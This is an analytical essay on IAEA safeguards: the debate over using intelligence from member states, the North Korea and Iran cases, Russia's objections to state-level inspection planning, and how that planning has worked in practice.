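The dispute goes back to Iraq. *IAEA Verification Activities* (Maslov and Ustinov, 2020) gives a Russian account of it, written by diplomats in a personal capacity. In December 1991 Hans Blix, then Director General, told the Board that an agency relying only on what officials in Baghdad said would have been a "paper tiger". He asked members to share information, including intelligence, about violations by others, and proposed that two specialists reporting directly to him assess it. Western governments agreed. The Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, objected that this would legitimise spying and interfere in states' internal affairs.

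In February 1992 the Board reaffirmed that the IAEA could obtain additional information, but it did not act on Blix's appeal to members to supply it. By May 1993 the Secretariat was collecting such information anyway. The Board had never decided how the Secretariat should handle it, and the argument resumed in 2012, when Russia and others began to question the state-level concept.

Russia's ambassador Grigory Berdennikov objected at an IAEA symposium that the agency has no mechanism to guarantee that outside information is authentic, so member states have to trust the Secretariat's choices (Berdennikov, 2014, *Statement by the Head of the Delegation of the Russian Federation*). He said that interested parties spread false allegations to put pressure on their rivals, sometimes when war is at stake, and that intelligence services may use inspectors to check their own leads. He wanted the IAEA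 to accept third-party information only if the supplier gave it officially and openly, and to disclose the information's source and defend its credibility before the Board.

Russia has since proposed a narrower rule. At the 2026 NPT review conference, after American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear sites, Russian delegate Mikhail Kondratenkov argued that the IAEA's conclusions may rest only on information whose credibility the Secretariat is "prepared to defend in an open debate" in the agency's governing bodies (*Statement by Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*). His wording does not require the IAEA to name its source, and it covers only conclusions, whereas Maslov and Ustinov would apply the same condition when the IAEA plans inspections.

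The information the IAEA receives about a state can be false. Before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, the United States and Britain alleged that Iraq had tried to buy uranium in Africa. The IAEA spent months trying to obtain the evidence, then received about a dozen pages of letters and other documents concerning Niger. In *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a series of conversations from PNNL, an American government laboratory, an IAEA official who examined the documents recalls that it was obvious within a couple of hours that they were wrong. Many people in national governments had already handled them. The official suspects that analysts there had shaped their work to please their superiors, who expected proof that Iraq had restarted its nuclear programme.

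### Validation, secrecy and the limits of declared data

Both sides can cite the Niger episode, which shows that governments pass on false documents but also that the IAEA can recognise them, even when powerful members want to believe them. The official credits inspectors' years in Iraq, which let them compare each new claim with a detailed picture of the old programme. In 2003 they could also go anywhere in the country to check a lead. In most states the IAEA knows less and has far weaker rights of access, so its success in Iraq is limited evidence of how well it would do elsewhere.

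The Secretariat also replies that it never acts on third-party information without analysing it. It says it has found some credible and some not, and that it compares each item with everything else it knows about the state.

Suppose that 5 out of 100 states have a hidden plant. A hostile government accuses 80 per cent of the guilty states (4) and 20 per cent of the innocent ones (19), so an accused state has a 17 per cent chance of being guilty. If inspectors take samples at the alleged site, they have a 60 per cent chance of detecting a real plant and a 1 per cent chance of a false alarm. A positive result raises the chance of guilt to 93 per cent, and a negative one lowers it to 8 per cent. If, instead, a second government repeats the accusation after hearing it from the same defector as the first, the chance stays at 17 per cent.

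A tip like this is a good reason to ask questions or request a visit, but a poor basis for a conclusion about the state. If the IAEA could not use it even for planning, inspectors would never take the sample that could clear the state or reveal a violation.

Secrecy makes the tip harder to check. Hibbs (2012) points out in *Intel Inside* that a government may degrade a photograph before sharing it, which makes it harder to authenticate. Governments do this to hide what their satellites can see, and they protect human informants even more carefully. Because the Board includes allies of the states under suspicion, having to reveal every source to it would endanger some informants, and the IAEA would probably receive fewer tips. Russia's narrower rule avoids part of this problem, because the Secretariat can often explain why it believes a claim without saying who made it.

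Western governments have nevertheless dismissed the Russian proposals as "micromanagement", according to Maslov and Ustinov. Western experts have been more open to them. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection, Berdennikov and another Russian expert proposed common principles with a former American diplomat and an Australian safeguards expert. They wrote that the Secretariat should be free to analyse any relevant information when deciding whether to investigate. It should then describe to the Board the information behind its conclusions and be prepared to defend that information in open discussion.

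The four also agree that the IAEA should base conclusions on its own safeguards activities. But they count analyzing information as one of these activities, so an IAEA assessment of a foreign intelligence document could qualify. Their wording does not make clear whether such a document can support a conclusion when inspectors have found nothing themselves.

Russia has supplied third-party information too. According to *IAEA Safeguards Development and Russia's National Interest* (Hibbs, 2014), Russia told the IAEA about South Africa's weapons-related work in the early 1990s, and in 2002 it provided information that supported the agency's doubts about American allegations against Iraq. If the IAEA had refused all third-party information, it would have had less evidence of South Africa's work and less evidence against the false allegations about Iraq.

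### North Korea, 1992–93

North Korea's safeguards agreement entered into force in April 1992. In May the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, in 1990, from damaged fuel rods at its nuclear centre in Yongbyon. Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and the waste from the same process. According to a former IAEA official in the PNNL conversations, the North Koreans allowed this without knowing how much the new laboratory methods could reveal.

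By July the results contradicted the declaration. The plutonium and the waste should have come from the same fuel, but they did not match. In his briefing to the UN Security Council, published by the IAEA (1993), Blix compared them to two odd gloves and said there should be two more to complete the pairs. The analysis suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, but it could not show whether the undeclared amount was grams or kilograms.

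The obvious next step was to look for the missing waste, which is much harder to hide than plutonium because reprocessing produces about 200 cubic metres of waste for each kilogram of plutonium. A third party had told the IAEA about possible waste sites at Yongbyon, and in September two IAEA officials visited one of them. They saw a single-storey building with some military equipment inside. Satellite pictures taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, which landscaping now concealed. Other pictures showed that North Korea was covering a second waste site with earth and had erased the road to it and planted trees. The officials had also visited another suspected location in September, but dropped it once they were convinced that it had nothing to do with nuclear work.

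North Korea refused further access, arguing that the sites were military and that the IAEA was relying on information from a third party. According to the *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the agency answered that its samples and North Korea's own statements had already cast doubt on the declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites.

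On 9 February 1993 the IAEA formally requested a special inspection. Later that month the Secretariat explained the discrepancies to the Board and showed it the satellite pictures. The Board called on North Korea to give access, without a vote. In March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, and on 1 April the Board found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. North Korea did not open either site, as 38 North's *Satellite Imagery Reveals New Activity at the Old Waste Site at Yongbyon* (2023) recounts.

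Here the Secretariat came close to passing Russia's test. It showed its main evidence to governments, including some that were friendly to North Korea, and persuaded them. The outside information was also easy to defend because it concerned physical places, the supplier let the Board see the pictures, and the IAEA had a separate reason, from its own samples, to look for waste. But the Board met in closed session because the material was confidential, so even this debate was open only to governments. Inspectors still did not get into the sites, even though the Secretariat had won the argument.

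Maslov and Ustinov write that third-party information was the basis for almost all the Board's findings of non-compliance, and they include North Korea among the six cases they list. This exaggerates the role of third-party information in North Korea, where the discrepancies in the samples came first. Their claim also fits Romania and Libya poorly, because those governments disclosed their own past violations.

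### Iran's alleged weapon studies, 2005–2015

In 2005 the IAEA began receiving documents about what it called Iran's "alleged studies". The documents described work on converting uranium, testing high explosives and redesigning a missile warhead, possibly to carry a nuclear device. The first collection came from one government and had more than a thousand pages. More than ten states eventually contributed information.

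Iran called the documents forgeries. It argued that anyone could have produced the electronic files and that they lacked the secrecy stamps one would expect. It accepted that some names and details were correct, but said the work they referred to was civilian or conventional military research. For years, the governments that had supplied the material did not let the IAEA give Iran copies of much of it, so Iran had to answer accusations without being able to examine all the evidence.

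In November 2011 the Director General, Yukiya Amano, judged the information credible overall and issued a detailed summary. Russia objected strongly and, according to Hibbs, also disliked how the IAEA had handled information about a former Soviet weapons scientist who had worked in Iran. Russia still voted that month with the large majority of the Board to express concern about Iran's programme.

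A year later, officials from a country critical of Iran leaked a graph to the Associated Press, saying openly that they wanted to strengthen the case against Iran. The graph appeared to show calculations for a nuclear explosion. Hibbs concluded from conversations with informed people that the IAEA had probably already seen it and debated internally whether it was genuine. Outside physicists soon noticed that the graph's numbers were inconsistent. Their discovery showed how wider scrutiny can find a weakness that a confidential process may leave unexplained, though it did not prove forgery, since real scientists make mistakes.

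After the nuclear deal of July 2015, Iran answered more of the IAEA's questions, and agency officials visited a disputed building at the Parchin military site. That December the IAEA concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued later. It judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. It found no credible signs that the work had continued after 2009 or that Iran had diverted nuclear material in connection with it. The Board then closed the matter.

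This conclusion contradicts Iran's claim that the whole story was invented, though it does not authenticate every document. It also does not support claims that Iran was still working on a bomb in the years just before the deal. Without outside information, the IAEA might never have learned of the work. Computer calculations and tests with ordinary explosives may involve no nuclear material, so inspectors can find little to measure. This also left the IAEA with fewer ways to check the documents than it had in North Korea.

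Judging the documents also required knowledge of weapon design, which few IAEA staff have. The four experts in the Nuclear Threat Initiative collection recommend asking specialists from the five nuclear-weapon states for help with such questions. But some of those states may have supplied the documents.

The Secretariat defended its assessment before the Board, but governments could not determine by debate or vote whether a file was genuine, and the suppliers controlled access to much of the evidence. A rule excluding everything the suppliers would not release might have kept the IAEA from investigating work that it later judged to be real. A more useful safeguard would be to let the accused state see enough of a document to respond before the IAEA bases a conclusion on it.

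The same dispute returned in 2018, when Israel announced that it had stolen half a ton of secret Iranian nuclear documents. Israel shared them with the IAEA, and by September its prime minister complained that the agency had done nothing. Amano replied that the IAEA took no information at face value and sent inspectors only when needed. In 2020 the agency asked to visit two undeclared sites in Iran, without mentioning the stolen documents. Iran answered that papers based on fabricated intelligence did not oblige it to consider such requests. In June the Board called on Iran to grant access, with Russia and China voting against.

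By the end of September, Iran had let inspectors into both sites, which were two of the three undeclared locations where the IAEA found particles of processed uranium. Inspectors could test a government's claim about a place by going there, whatever the government's motives, but they had no comparable way to test a page of calculations.

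## Russia's objections and the dispute over discrimination

Russia's complaint about foreign intelligence was part of a wider case against planning inspections by country. Russia argued that if officials could inspect the same type of reactor differently in two states, they could also be lenient with friendly governments and strict with others. The IAEA had been writing plans for individual states since 2001, and Russia had supported the earlier reforms. But Russia did not object to the state-level concept until June 2012, when the agency was preparing to apply it everywhere.

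### The plan to cover every state

The agency had announced this extension years before. In *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Rockwood traces it to the safeguards report for 2004, in which the IAEA said it would eventually use the concept in all states with a CSA. In 2010 the safeguards department included the extension in its strategic plan for 2012–2023. That November the department's head, Herman Nackaerts, told an IAEA symposium that existing methods were "still very much prescriptive and criteria driven" and that the agency should make better use of its information. Mayhew thinks Nackaerts probably wanted to raise awareness of an established practice but gave member states the impression that it was new.

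The IAEA's terminology added to the dispute. Staff called the system "information-driven safeguards", a term that came from the Director General's standing group of outside advisers. One adviser, John Carlson, told Mayhew that the group had preferred it to "risk-informed" because "risk" might suggest subjective judgements. But some governments took "information" to mean intelligence, and the IAEA dropped the term after 2011.

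By then intelligence was a contentious subject. In June 2011 the Board had found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, largely on information from the United States, and that November Amano had published his summary of Iran's alleged weapons work. The next annual safeguards report, which the Board discussed in June 2012, described the state-specific factors and the evaluation groups in more detail than before. Many embassies in Vienna have few staff, who cover several subjects and move on after a few years, so some governments were learning for the first time about a practice that the Secretariat considered settled.

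### The Board debate and the assurances of 2014

*Russia's Safeguards Problem* (Hibbs, 2012) cites people who attended the June meeting and said Russia's attack had left some of those present in shock. At the General Conference in September, Russia accused the Secretariat of applying the Conference's resolutions selectively and of choosing inspection methods "behind closed doors". The Conference asked the Director General to report to the Board on the concept.

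Amano's report of August 2013 was 11 pages long, and both Mayhew and Rockwood call the reaction to it vitriolic. The Secretariat made matters worse by contradicting itself. According to people at the Board meeting that September, one senior official explained how the state-level concept differed from integrated safeguards, while another said they were the same. Many Board members supported the report, but the Board only took note of it and of Amano's promise to write a fuller one. The General Conference then added that the new document should go to the Board "for consideration and action". It also stressed in its safeguards resolution, for the first time, that safeguards should remain non-discriminatory.

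Tero Varjoranta, who became head of the safeguards department in October 2013, spent much of the following year answering questions. The Secretariat invited every member state to submit questions, sorted them by theme and held technical meetings open to all members. Berdennikov counted seven rounds. The supplementary document of more than 60 pages, issued in August 2014, came out of these meetings, and some of the more outspoken critics received it well.

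It contained several assurances, which the General Conference has since repeated. Its resolution of September 2024, published by the IAEA, lists five:

- The state-level concept gives neither states nor the IAEA any new rights or obligations, and does not reinterpret existing ones.
- It applies to all states, but only within the limits of each state's safeguards agreement.
- The IAEA will not use it to obtain the information and access that only an Additional Protocol provides.
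- The IAEA will consult closely with each state, particularly about work on its territory.
- The IAEA will use safeguards information only to carry out safeguards under that state's agreement.

Berdennikov pointed to further promises in the 2014 document. One was that the reform was meant to make safeguards more efficient, not to shift inspection effort from one group of states to another. Another was that path analysis would focus on nuclear material and avoid weapon design. He welcomed this partly because it made the IAEA less likely to spread weapons knowledge by accident.

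These assurances protect a state from demands for new kinds of access, but much less from more frequent use of the access the IAEA already has. The legal limits on inspection are so high that the agency could visit one country's reactor much more often without claiming a new right or reinterpreting an old one. Berdennikov's remaining objections were mostly about this discretion.

### Russia's case for predictable rules

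Berdennikov said the older system set inspections in advance, based on the amount and type of nuclear material and the type of plant. States with the same kind of safeguards agreement faced the same requirements, "regardless of their affiliation or political system". Officials had little opportunity to let politics affect their work, and governments could see that each decision had a technical basis.

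Under the state-level concept, the Secretariat sets the frequency and intensity of inspection for each state as a whole. Berdennikov accepted that this might save scarce inspection time by directing it to points of real concern, but he feared that it could also turn safeguards into a way to pressure some countries and reward others for political loyalty. He wanted firmer limits on what the Secretariat could decide by itself. He did not ask the IAEA to return to the Safeguards Criteria, and he thought it reasonable to begin with the 53 states then under integrated safeguards.

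Apart from his conditions on third-party information, he had two main demands. He wanted a complete list of factors that were objective in themselves, which in his view excluded cooperation and the agency's experience in a state. He also wanted a special procedure for states with a CSA but no Additional Protocol. If the IAEA saw signs of undeclared work in such a state, it would first ask for an explanation and, if the answer was unsatisfactory, report to the Board, which would decide what to do.

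Brazil illustrates the reason for this procedure. It has no protocol, so it cannot receive the broader conclusion, the finding that would allow the IAEA to reduce its checks. The agency could therefore keep adding checks for years, which Berdennikov called an "endless quest". But his remedy would turn routine technical questions into diplomatic disputes. Staff can often settle a small discrepancy with another visit or sample. Under his procedure, they would first have to take every unsatisfactory answer to 35 governments, and the accused state's rivals would have a vote.

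Russia is also defending equal treatment that does not apply to Russia itself. The old rules were uniform only among states with the same kind of agreement, and the five nuclear-weapon states have voluntary offer agreements that leave most of their plants uninspected under either system. Rockwood found Russia's campaign surprising for this reason, although Hibbs heard that Moscow did not object to the IAEA using the concept in Russia. Russia's objections could still be right, but none of its own reactors stood to face the heavier inspection schedule.

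### Other critics, and the question of motive

Accounts of the closed meetings seldom name the other critics, but some of their complaints differed from Russia's. Some critics suspected the IAEA of using the concept as a "back door" to the Additional Protocol, so that a state could refuse the protocol and still face its measures. Argentina, Brazil, Egypt and Iran, none of which has a protocol in force, had the most to lose if this was true. Hibbs reports a related worry that the agency would stop trying to persuade every state to accept the protocol once it had another way to get what it wanted.

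Other governments complained that only states under integrated safeguards had received state-level approaches. This is the opposite objection, since it treats exclusion from the new system as the problem. Some delegations also believed that the Secretariat had consulted certain members and ignored the rest. The 2014 meetings addressed that complaint directly, but they could do less about the concern over a back door, because a government that distrusts the Secretariat has little reason to trust its written assurances.

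Most of the people Hibbs questioned in 2012 thought Russia's real motives were political. They pointed to its fear that the United States might use IAEA findings to justify military action, and to quarrels over missile defence, Syria and Libya. The main Western governments on the Board supported the concept, which fits this explanation. But Hibbs had spent months asking what exactly Russia objected to and found that Moscow did not want to discuss it, so his account relies heavily on other people's impressions. Mayhew puts more weight on poor communication by the Secretariat, but neither explanation settles whether the objections are sound.

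Hibbs also found that one of Russia's complaints had substance. The IAEA found Iran non-compliant for unreported nuclear work but made no such finding against South Korea, whose scientists had secretly enriched uranium with lasers. Some Western experts agreed with Russia that this was a double standard, though many added that Iran had deceived inspectors systematically and on a much larger scale. Russian critics have since repeated the comparison. At a seminar held by the PIR Center (2021), a graduate student, Savva Nikulin, cited Iran, Egypt and South Korea as cases of politicised safeguards and argued that the state-level concept greatly increases the danger of politicisation.

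The South Korean case is weak evidence for that argument because it concerned the response to a violation that was already known, not how staff plan inspections. It is also hard to reconcile with Russia's remedy of giving the Board more control over inspections. The Board, whose members are governments, decides whether a state has complied. If politics did protect South Korea, more Board control would not obviously make inspections less political.

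### Did the IAEA have the authority?

Amano's 2013 report began with the legal claim that, under a CSA, the IAEA has the right and the duty to verify that a state's declarations are both correct and complete. Daniel Joyner, a specialist in international law, attacked this claim in Arms Control Law's *The New IAEA State Level Safeguards Approach Report*. If the agency had always had the authority to look for undeclared material, he asked, why did it need the Additional Protocol? He quoted David Fischer's history of the IAEA, published by the agency itself, which describes the protocol as providing legal authority for measures beyond the existing system. Joyner concluded that the IAEA's lawyers had revised the account of the agency's authority so that they could treat states without a protocol, such as Iran, as if they had one.

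Rockwood, who led the IAEA's legal work on safeguards until November 2013, uses the text of the model CSA to defend the agency's reading. Paragraph 2 obliges the IAEA to ensure that safeguards apply to "all" nuclear material in peaceful activities. During the negotiations of 1970 and 1971, the drafters rejected one government's proposal to limit inspections to the material a state had reported.

She also cites decisions that governments made before anyone had proposed the protocol. In September 1991 the Board and the General Conference asked the Director General to verify that South Africa's inventory was correct and complete. The Board relied on the same reading in its February 1992 statement on special inspections and in its demand for access in North Korea a year later.

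Critics replied that some of these decisions concerned single countries, and that others were only summaries by the Board's chairman. Rockwood answers that all CSAs are the same in substance, so an interpretation that applies to South Africa also applies to Iran. She also points out that the Board has used chairman's summaries for its most serious matters, including non-compliance by Iraq and Romania.

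Rockwood's answer to Joyner's question is that a duty can exist without good tools for carrying it out. A tax office, for example, may have to check that people report all their income long before the law lets it see their bank accounts. A CSA requires the IAEA to verify that a state's declarations are complete, but gives it little beyond special inspections to do so. The protocol provides regular access. Fischer's history is compatible with this. In the passage Joyner quotes, Fischer describes what inspectors concentrated on during routine inspections and notes that states had to report all their material. Rockwood was defending work she had been responsible for, but readers can check the text and the decisions themselves.

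Some critics argued more narrowly that the IAEA may follow up signs of undeclared work but may not go looking for them. Rockwood replies that an agency that does not look is unlikely to find anything. Such a rule would also mean that the better a state hid its programme, the less right the IAEA would have to search for it.

Joyner's argument about access is stronger. A duty to verify completeness does not entitle the IAEA to enter a centrifuge workshop in a state without a protocol, and this was conceded in the assurances of 2014. Valery Bytchkov, a Russian safeguards expert, told Mayhew that both sides can find support in the model CSA. He said its first part, which sets out principles, provides a sufficient basis for the state-level concept, while its second part, which contains the procedures, is built around individual facilities, as the older agreements were.

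Joyner also objected on grounds of fairness. He was shocked that path analysis treats every state without nuclear weapons as a possible violator, and predicted that the IAEA would ease off on "good states" and pursue a list of "suspect states". Treating every such state as a possible violator was not new, since the Criteria were based on the same assumption. His prediction was more accurate, since the broader conclusion does divide states into those with lighter inspections and those without. However, a state can be denied lighter inspections without being under suspicion.

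### Taking note and approving

Russia says the Board should have approved the new system even if the IAEA has the legal authority for it. The Board approved the model CSA and the Model Additional Protocol, but it has only "taken note" of the documents on state-level planning.

Specialists disagree about what it means for the Board to "take note" of something. Rockwood calls the phrase neutral, meaning that the Board acknowledges receiving information without approving or disapproving of it. Mayhew says that at the IAEA it is usually taken to mean approval. The agency's website supports Mayhew's reading, because it said the Board had approved the framework for integrated safeguards in March 2002, when formally the Board had taken note of it.

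The Board has backed integrated safeguards more clearly than the extension of state-level approaches to other countries. In 2002, besides taking note, it asked the Director General to proceed with integrated safeguards as more protocols came into force. In 2013 the Secretariat asked the Board only to take note. In 2014 the Board took note again, although the General Conference had sent it the document for "action".

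The Secretariat maintains that it needs no further approval. When the Board approves a safeguards agreement, it authorises the Director General to carry it out, and the Secretariat considers planning inspections part of that job. The Safeguards Criteria, the rules Russia prefers, are a precedent, since the Secretariat developed them in informal consultation with member states. Berdennikov accepted that the Director General has this authority, but replied that nothing prevents the Board or the General Conference from setting the main parameters, and that their involvement matters more when each state gets its own plan.

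These positions are compatible, because the Board may impose limits at any time and the Director General may continue until it does. Berdennikov cited no rule that requires the Board to approve changes in how inspectors plan their work. His argument for a Board decision is political, and it is reasonable as a political argument, because governments are more likely to accept a system that their representatives have debated and adopted. In 2012 Hibbs thought Russia was the only country that wanted the Board to decide the matter.

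### From the settlement of 2014 to the failed resolutions of 2026

The General Conference adopted its 2014 safeguards resolution by consensus, and Berdennikov praised it. He particularly valued a paragraph that requires the state's agreement on practical arrangements for new measures in the field. He had feared that without it, "consultation" would mean the Secretariat briefing a government on decisions it had already made. The paragraph lets a state negotiate how the IAEA will install and run a camera, for example, but does not let the state veto the agency's objectives or priorities.

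The resolution of September 2024 keeps this paragraph and offers something to each side. It says that the IAEA should use only objective factors and leave out "political or other extraneous considerations". It separates legal obligations from voluntary measures, and asks for more reports that take account of questions some members have raised. It also encourages the Secretariat to continue with state-level approaches. It calls a CSA with an Additional Protocol "the enhanced verification standard", but only for states that have both, so the standard does not apply to Brazil, which never accepted it.

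The IAEA had meanwhile gone ahead with state-level approaches. It finished updating the 53 existing ones in 2016 and wrote 62 new ones in 2017, at least 57 of them for states without the broader conclusion. In 2018 the Director General reported to the Board on what the agency had learned from states under integrated safeguards.

None of this satisfied Russia. In the 2025 *Statement by the Representative of the Russian Federation Mr. Mikhail Kondratenkov*, Russia told NPT parties that it was still waiting for a comprehensive report and that the Board should consider and approve it. At the May 2026 review conference, Kondratenkov said that state-level approaches would remain "merely an experiment" by the Secretariat and interested states until the Board received such a report for decision.

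That description is hard to reconcile with the record. The Board asked the Director General to proceed with integrated safeguards in 2002, and the General Conference has encouraged state-level approaches in resolutions, one of which Russia welcomed. By 2026 the IAEA had been using these approaches for 25 years. Kondratenkov is correct on the narrower point that the Board has never formally approved the concept as a whole.

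The General Conference has recently found it harder to agree on safeguards resolutions. Its 2024 resolution asked for a progress report, which the IAEA published in August 2025. It is unclear whether the Conference then adopted a new general resolution on safeguards, because a document list from the IAEA (2025) includes fifteen resolutions on other subjects and a sixteenth with no subject given. The Conference adopted no general safeguards resolution in September 2026. RIA Novosti's *Генконференция МАГАТЭ в этом году не приняла ни одной из пяти резолюций* (2026) reports an announcement by Russia's mission in Vienna that delegations had failed to agree on any of the five traditional resolutions, including the one on safeguards. Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reports an announcement by Egypt's foreign ministry that the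 Conference had adopted a separate Egyptian resolution on safeguards in the Middle East.

All five resolutions failed together, so their failure is weak evidence of a new dispute over the state-level concept. The 2014 assurances do not depend on a yearly vote, because the Director General gave them in his own document. But the Conference missed a chance to renew those assurances, and the resolutions had been the main place where critics and supporters agreed on wording.

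### Is it discrimination?

People who call the system discriminatory may mean that the IAEA inspects identical plants differently, that some states receive a much larger share of inspections, or that officials treat a state worse for reasons unrelated to verification. How the old and new systems compare depends on which of these they mean.

| Question | Uniform rules for facilities | State-level approaches |
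|---|---|---|
| Do identical plants get different inspections? | Not under the same type of agreement | Yes, by design |
| Do some states carry far more inspection? | Yes, those with many plants | Yes, but lighter schedules can narrow the gap |
| Can irrelevant grounds affect the plan? | There is little room for them at declared plants | The rules forbid it, but staff have more discretion |

Treating plants equally can conflict with giving states an equal load. In the earlier example, a state with forty power reactors receives 160 inspections a year under the Criteria, and a state with one reactor receives 4. If only the larger state has the broader conclusion, its total might fall to 48, reducing the ratio between the two states from 40:1 to 12:1. But the larger state's reactors would then average 1.2 inspections each, while the smaller state's reactor would still get four. Using accurate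 figures, a diplomat from the larger state could call the old system unfair because of the total number of inspections, and a diplomat from the smaller state could call the new system unfair because of the number per reactor.

Neither kind of inequality shows that the IAEA is biased. If the agency has good evidence that one state has no secret reprocessing plant but lacks such evidence about another, it has a relevant reason to treat their reactors differently. Applying uniform rules was also a choice, because it meant disregarding this difference.

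The largest inequality is in the treaty, which does not require the five nuclear-weapon states to accept inspection. Joyner doubts that any of the five would ever consent to the kind of state-level scrutiny he describes. A return to uniform rules would not remove this privilege.

The remaining accusation, that the IAEA treats states differently on irrelevant grounds, matters most. The IAEA answers that it can "differentiate between States without discrimination" because it uses the same objectives, factors and procedures for every state with the same type of agreement. A common procedure is necessary but not sufficient. For example, an agency that halved inspections for every member of one military alliance would also be applying a single rule to everyone. The criteria in the rule must be relevant to finding diverted or undeclared material.

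Most of the IAEA's criteria pass this test. Access under a protocol, the size of the fuel cycle and the accuracy of the accounts all affect how much the agency knows, or how quickly a state could make weapons material. The criteria are harder to apply, for example when staff must decide how many extra days of inspection a late report justifies. If staff consistently chose more days for governments they distrusted, the results would look biased even though the written rule looked neutral.

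Berdennikov was therefore right that the new system is more exposed to politics than the Criteria were. But he did not show that politics had influenced it. In his 2014 statement, he named no state that got more inspections than its technical circumstances warranted.

### What outsiders cannot check

He would find it hard to name one, because the IAEA does not show its state-level approaches even to the states they concern. In the earlier example, Belmark could count its 26 person-days of inspection and complain about them, but it could not see how staff had ranked its possible routes to a weapon, what chance they wanted of detecting each one, or whether they had treated Ardia's late reports more leniently in an earlier year. The annual safeguards report gives governments the conclusion for each group of states, which reveals little about how the agency reached its inspection plans.

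Secrecy makes the charge of discrimination as hard to rebut as to prove. The IAEA can describe its procedures and internal reviews, but it cannot prove to a sceptical government that two similar states received similar plans unless someone outside the Secretariat compares the plans.

A reviewer with confidential access could make such a comparison. Suppose the reviewer finds 20 pairs of states that match closely in their agreements, conclusions, nuclear plants and cooperation, with only one state in each pair allied to the United States. If alliances play no part, the non-allied state should have the heavier plan in about 10 of the 20 pairs. There is only about a 2 per cent probability that it would have the heavier plan in 15 or more pairs by chance, so that result would need an explanation.

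Good matches are rare, though, because few countries have similar nuclear programmes. With five pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation only if the state outside the alliance had the heavier plan in all five, which would happen about 3 per cent of the time without bias. Such a review could expose gross favouritism but would probably miss a mild bias. It could still identify individual plans with no technical justification, which governments cannot find now.

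### Where Russian and American experts agreed

Between 2019 and 2020, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Center for Energy and Security Studies (CENESS), a Moscow research centre, brought together former officials and safeguards experts, most of them Russian or American, to look for common ground. The participants spoke for themselves, not for their governments, although officials from both countries observed some meetings. The project's two leaders had expected a repeat of the quarrels in Vienna but found wide agreement. Nationality often did not explain the disagreements that remained. Russians and Americans who had worked at the IAEA tended to side with each other against participants who had represented governments.

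Berdennikov and three other participants drafted a set of common principles. They define non-discrimination as using common criteria to decide how intensively the IAEA verifies each state, and they accept that the resulting inspections will differ. This definition is close to the IAEA's own. The four add the condition that verification and the drawing of conclusions must be transparent, because otherwise states cannot judge whether the IAEA is following the other principles. The Secretariat has not met this condition.

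Their text also includes much of what Berdennikov had asked for in 2014. It recommends that the Secretariat give the Board a complete list of objective factors and report any later change to it. In a state without a protocol, the IAEA may assess signs of undeclared activity and ask for clarification, and should take the matter to the Board if the state does not cooperate enough. Berdennikov and his Russian co-author accepted in turn that a CSA and a protocol together should become the recognised standard for verification.

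The four wrote that the Secretariat should report to the Board on the state-level concept, but they did not say that the Board must approve it, which is still disputed in Vienna. Berdennikov thus endorsed a version of the system without the formal decision that Russia has continued to demand.

Other participants wanted the IAEA to set measurable performance targets, especially for the search for undeclared activities, and to include more in its annual report about how it develops its approaches and how well they work. Several proposed bringing back a classified technical report that the IAEA used to give member states with the annual report. Several also suggested giving the standing advisory group a larger role or appointing a "safeguards auditor".

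The auditor is the most promising of these ideas for testing the charge of discrimination. Publishing the approaches would help states that want to cheat, and giving them to the Board would reveal them to the governments under inspection. Instead, a small team from several regions could read the approaches in confidence, compare those for similar states, and tell the Board whether the differences had technical reasons. Russia would have to trust the auditors, but this would take less trust than letting the Secretariat judge its own work.

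## What state-level approaches have changed in practice

Governments have to judge state-level planning mainly by what the Secretariat reports about it. The IAEA has published counts of its plans, yearly totals of inspection work, and short accounts of what happened when it revised the plans. Planning by country has clearly spread and does not seem to have added much work in the field. It is much harder to tell whether it has made the IAEA better at finding a hidden weapons programme.

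### From 53 states to 131

In 2014 the IAEA had state-level approaches for 53 states, all under integrated safeguards. By 30 June 2018 the IAEA counted 131.

| Safeguards in force, June 2018 | States with a state-level approach |
|---|---|
| CSA and protocol, with the broader conclusion | 67 (53 updated, 14 new) |
| CSA and protocol, without the broader conclusion | 34 |
| CSA without protocol | 29 (28 with a small quantities protocol) |
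| Voluntary offer agreement and protocol | 1 |

The IAEA had state-level approaches for 101 of the 126 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement (CSA) and an Additional Protocol, but for only 29 of the 48 with a CSA alone. All but one of those 29 had hardly any nuclear material to check.

In its safeguards report for 2019, the IAEA listed 131 states with a CSA and a state-level approach, only one more than in mid-2018. These states held 97 per cent of the safeguarded material in all states with a CSA, because countries with large power programmes, such as Japan and Canada, already had approaches. That share is a poor guide to how well the IAEA has covered the states that worry other governments, since a weapon takes only kilograms of material. Brazil, Egypt and Iran were among the states without an approach, which together held the remaining 3 per cent.

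The IAEA has since concentrated on redoing existing plans with its revised method. It had finished 30 by the end of 2023. In the year to June 2025 it wrote 3 new plans and updated 12, for a total of 45, all for states with the broader conclusion. About 75 states have that conclusion, so at the same pace the agency would need roughly two more years to finish this first group.

### What happened to the number of inspections

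In 2018 the Director General sent the Board a review of state-level approaches in states under integrated safeguards (GOV/2018/20), which Australia's ambassador welcomed at the Board's September meeting. According to Hammer (2018), in *IAEA Board of Governors Meeting*, the IAEA had updated the approaches without extra resources and was making better use of those it had. Hammer also reported that uniform procedures had made safeguards more consistent and that member states' feedback was broadly positive.

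Hammer gave no figures for inspections or costs and mentioned no problems, and Australia already strongly supported the concept. Updating the plans within existing resources shows that the work needed no extra money, but not that it saved any. Hammer told the Board that the review fully met the General Conference's request for a report, but Russia was still demanding a comprehensive one in 2026.

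In August 2025, the IAEA reported on the 45 plans it had made with the revised method. In almost all of the states covered, it expected to carry out the same number of verification activities in the field each year as before, or fewer. In a few states, it needed a limited increase to meet the new performance targets. Even where the total stayed the same, the work sometimes shifted from one part of a state's nuclear programme to another.

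Most of the 45 states already had a state-level approach, so the IAEA was largely comparing an older version of planning by country with a newer one. The comparison therefore does not measure what the agency saved by moving away from the Safeguards Criteria. The bigger savings came earlier, when integrated safeguards cut routine visits to power reactors.

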